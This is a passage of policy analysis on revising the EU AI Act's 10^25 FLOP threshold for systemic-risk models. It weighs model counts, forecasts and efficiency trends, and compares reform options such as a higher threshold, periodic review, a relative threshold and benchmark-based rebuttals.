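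The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law, which is consistent with the Digital Omnibus leaving Article 51 unchanged.

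*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. The procedural rules for enforcing Chapter V topped the list and became law in the summer. The threshold review has moved more slowly. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. A review could also leave the threshold unchanged.

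### Where 10^25 came from

When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known advanced model and Google had just announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.0 Ultra with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 was just low enough to include both. The European Commission also says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros.

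Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for using compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can at least partly check the estimate. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly spares small developers. Compute is also related to capability. In their later study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs produced models that predicted text better.

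A first filter is supposed to select models for closer examination, so that better evidence can decide their classification. The Act follows this approach only in part, because a model that passes 10^25 FLOP is subject to all the systemic-risk duties immediately and is examined more closely only if its provider files a rebuttal.

Compute has also become a less reliable predictor of capability. Erben and colleagues point out that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any one of them. Developers now also get more capability from the stages after pre-training. About 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, went to those stages.

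### How many models are above it

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Developers announced 4 of them in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Epoch AI inferred many of the compute figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. There seems to be no later count of similar quality, so the Commission's notifications may now be the best data, but they are confidential.

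Several researchers have published forecasts.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 10 to 80, with a median of about 30 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 61 to 528, with a median of 235 |

Erben and colleagues' range is so wide that almost any result would fit it. The mid-2025 count was near the bottom of the range and would rise to only 55 if all 22 doubtful models were included. Their study also mentions aggressive projections of hundreds of models by 2026, but nothing published since has confirmed them.

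The forecast in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) looks more plausible. If developers kept adding 24 models a year, their pace in early 2025, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, which is within the forecast range even without any acceleration.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers models with a new training run and leaves out later versions of the same model. Its median forecast assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. That forecast may be too high. In mid-2025 only two models were estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

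### Why the evidence pulls both ways

Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and they have opposite effects. Better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

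Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. The next table starts from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. One column shows the threshold rising 4.6-fold a year, in step with the largest training runs, and the other shows it falling to match a fixed level of capability.

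| Date | Following the largest runs | Following the capability of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| December 2024 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| December 2026 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years the two figures differ by a factor of about 21,000. The lower one is below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Both growth rates are uncertain, but the two approaches would still give very different figures if the rates were half as high.

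The Act's definition supports a threshold that tracks the leading models, because it ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models rather than to a fixed level such as that of GPT-4 in 2023. If every developer becomes six times more efficient, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP improves, but so do its rivals, and it gets no closer to the most advanced models. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold only if some developers gain much more than others, or if the leaders use the gains to save compute instead of building better models with the same amount.

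Developers have tended to use their efficiency gains to build larger models, according to Erben and colleagues. The researchers warn that if developers instead kept their existing base models and improved them with post-training that uses little compute, capabilities could advance while total compute hardly grew. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

If it did happen, new frontier models could stay under 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold at that level would not cover them. The researchers doubt that a much lower threshold would solve the problem, because it would cover a large number of other models without reliably identifying the most advanced ones.

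### A higher fixed number

In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They wanted it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to evaluate properly. They thought 10^25 included older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They also noted that society may adapt to a capability, for instance by using other AI models for defence, so a model that was dangerous when it appeared may become less so.

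France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in July 2025. A higher threshold could help the French company Mistral, the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, which has two models from 2024 at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could not change the threshold simply to help Mistral, because Article 51(3) ties any change to the state of the art, but it could argue that models of that size are no longer close to the state of the art.

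With a threshold of 10^26, the presumption would apply to only 2 of the 25 models on the list that have a compute estimate. It would not cover OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for which the estimate of 5.0 × 10^25 is speculative. Erben and colleagues would rely on designation for capable models below the threshold, but they had in mind capabilities that spread to models trained with less compute after the leading models had reached them. If the leading models were themselves below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate some of the best-known models one at a time.

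The study's recommendation also depended on compute growing faster than efficiency. Erben and colleagues called this uncertain and warned that a reversal could require a lower threshold. The reversal may already have happened, because Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate for efficiency exceeds the four- to fivefold annual growth in compute that the study used.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would make most rebuttals unnecessary. The hypothetical provider and others with mediocre models just over 10^25 would no longer need one. The remaining cases would be unusual, such as a developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a failed design, which better fits the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2). For efficient models under the new threshold, the burden of proof would move from the provider to the Commission.

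### Regular reviews

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, so Erben and colleagues propose reviewing it twice a year. The regulator would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. It would also set the threshold high enough to allow for a doubling of training compute before the next review. Better data on efficiency would be expensive, because it requires training models with and without each new technique. Erben and colleagues ask whether the authorities could pay for such experiments.

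Two changes a year would be difficult under Article 97, because if Parliament or the Council used the full six months, one change would take effect just as the next was due. Developers could also time their training runs around a known review date, or publish selected information to influence the result. In the body of their study, Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react more quickly but would make the rules less predictable. The Commission could combine the two approaches by having the AI Office monitor developments continuously and changing the threshold at most once a year.

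Reviews would keep the need for rebuttals from growing, though they would not remove it. If the threshold stays at 10^25 while training gets cheaper, more and more providers will have to show that their ordinary models are exceptions.

### A threshold relative to the largest model

The Commission could also tie the threshold to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the number of models above the threshold fairly stable. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 is only 11 notable models that year with more than a tenth of the largest one's compute, compared with a total of 235 above 10^26 FLOP.

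The largest model on the mid-2025 list is Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25. Six models with compute estimates are above it. One is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then more than a year old, while the newer and better Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below it at 3.4 × 10^25. A relative threshold can therefore favour efficient developers as much as a fixed one does.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest estimate could also move suddenly. Before Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, the largest estimate on the list was 5.0 × 10^25, which would have put the threshold at 5.0 × 10^24. Grok-3's release would have raised it ninefold and taken many of xAI's rivals out of the presumption. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the general trend in training compute instead of a single model. Even then, developers could influence the figure by announcing or hiding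 large runs, and a provider might not know in March which threshold would apply in October. It is doubtful whether a court would accept a legal duty that depends on other companies' confidential figures.

Few providers would need a rebuttal under this rule, since a model within a factor of ten of the largest is usually quite advanced. Providers just above the threshold might do better to wait for a rival to release a larger model, which would raise the threshold, than to contest their classification.

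### A capability test

CERRE (2025), a think tank that studies regulation, criticises the compute thresholds as one-dimensional and a departure from the Act's technologically neutral approach. A capability test would address this objection. It would also cover a frontier model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, or with 8 × 10^24, and exclude a weak one trained with ten times as much.

Some in the industry have asked for a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. If providers could choose, however, those with inefficient models would pick the capability test, and those with efficient models would pick compute. Only models above both thresholds would still be classified as posing systemic risk.

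A compulsory test avoids this problem but brings back the difficulties of benchmarking, such as saturation and deliberately low scores. There is also no score before training, which is when the Commission wants to hear about a model. The procedure is also slow, and Artificial Analysis revises its index so often that a delegated act naming a particular version could be obsolete before the objection period ended. The Commission could avoid this by defining the score relative to a reference model and letting the AI Office choose the tests, if a court accepted that much discretion.

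Under this option, providers contesting their models' capability would no longer have to guess which models count as the most advanced, because the test would define the cutoff. They would instead argue about forecasts and test conditions. A provider whose model had clearly passed the cutoff could only claim that the model presented no systemic risk.

### Compute and capability together

The Commission could keep a compute threshold and use benchmarks to exclude weaker models above it from the systemic-risk classification. Suppose it kept 10^25 FLOP and published a benchmark score below which it would normally accept that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. If that score were 80 and a provider credibly forecast that its model would score 72, the provider would send its trial results and get a quick answer. If the forecast were 79, the provider would still have to make a full argument.

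A change to Article 51(2) would need careful drafting, because the Commission derives the duty to notify from the presumption. If the presumption required both a large amount of compute and a high score, a provider that expected a low score might conclude that it had nothing to notify, and the Commission would lose the chance to check. It would be simpler to leave the presumption alone and state in the guidelines that the Commission will accept a low score as evidence in a rebuttal, which would not require a delegated act.

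Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, support both a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so a published score would mainly make that process faster and more predictable.

This option would still miss frontier models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could add a further threshold for them, perhaps 10^24 FLOP combined with a very high benchmark score. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the same compute figure for models that reuse other models, but without a benchmark requirement. A threshold that low, based on compute alone, would cover a great many ordinary models and lead to many more rebuttals.

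Keeping the threshold at 10^25 and making it easy to remove weak models from the class seems safer than raising the threshold to 10^26. An ordinary model above the threshold means some months of extra work for its provider, while a frontier model below it may reach the market without any systemic-risk assessment. The main argument against this approach is the AI Office's limited staff. If the Office cannot decide simple cases within a few weeks, providers would wait as long as they do now, even with a published score, and a moderate increase, to perhaps 3 × 10^25, would be easier to defend. By Epoch AI's estimates, that increase would remove 13 of the 25 models from the presumption, all but one of them from 2024 or earlier.
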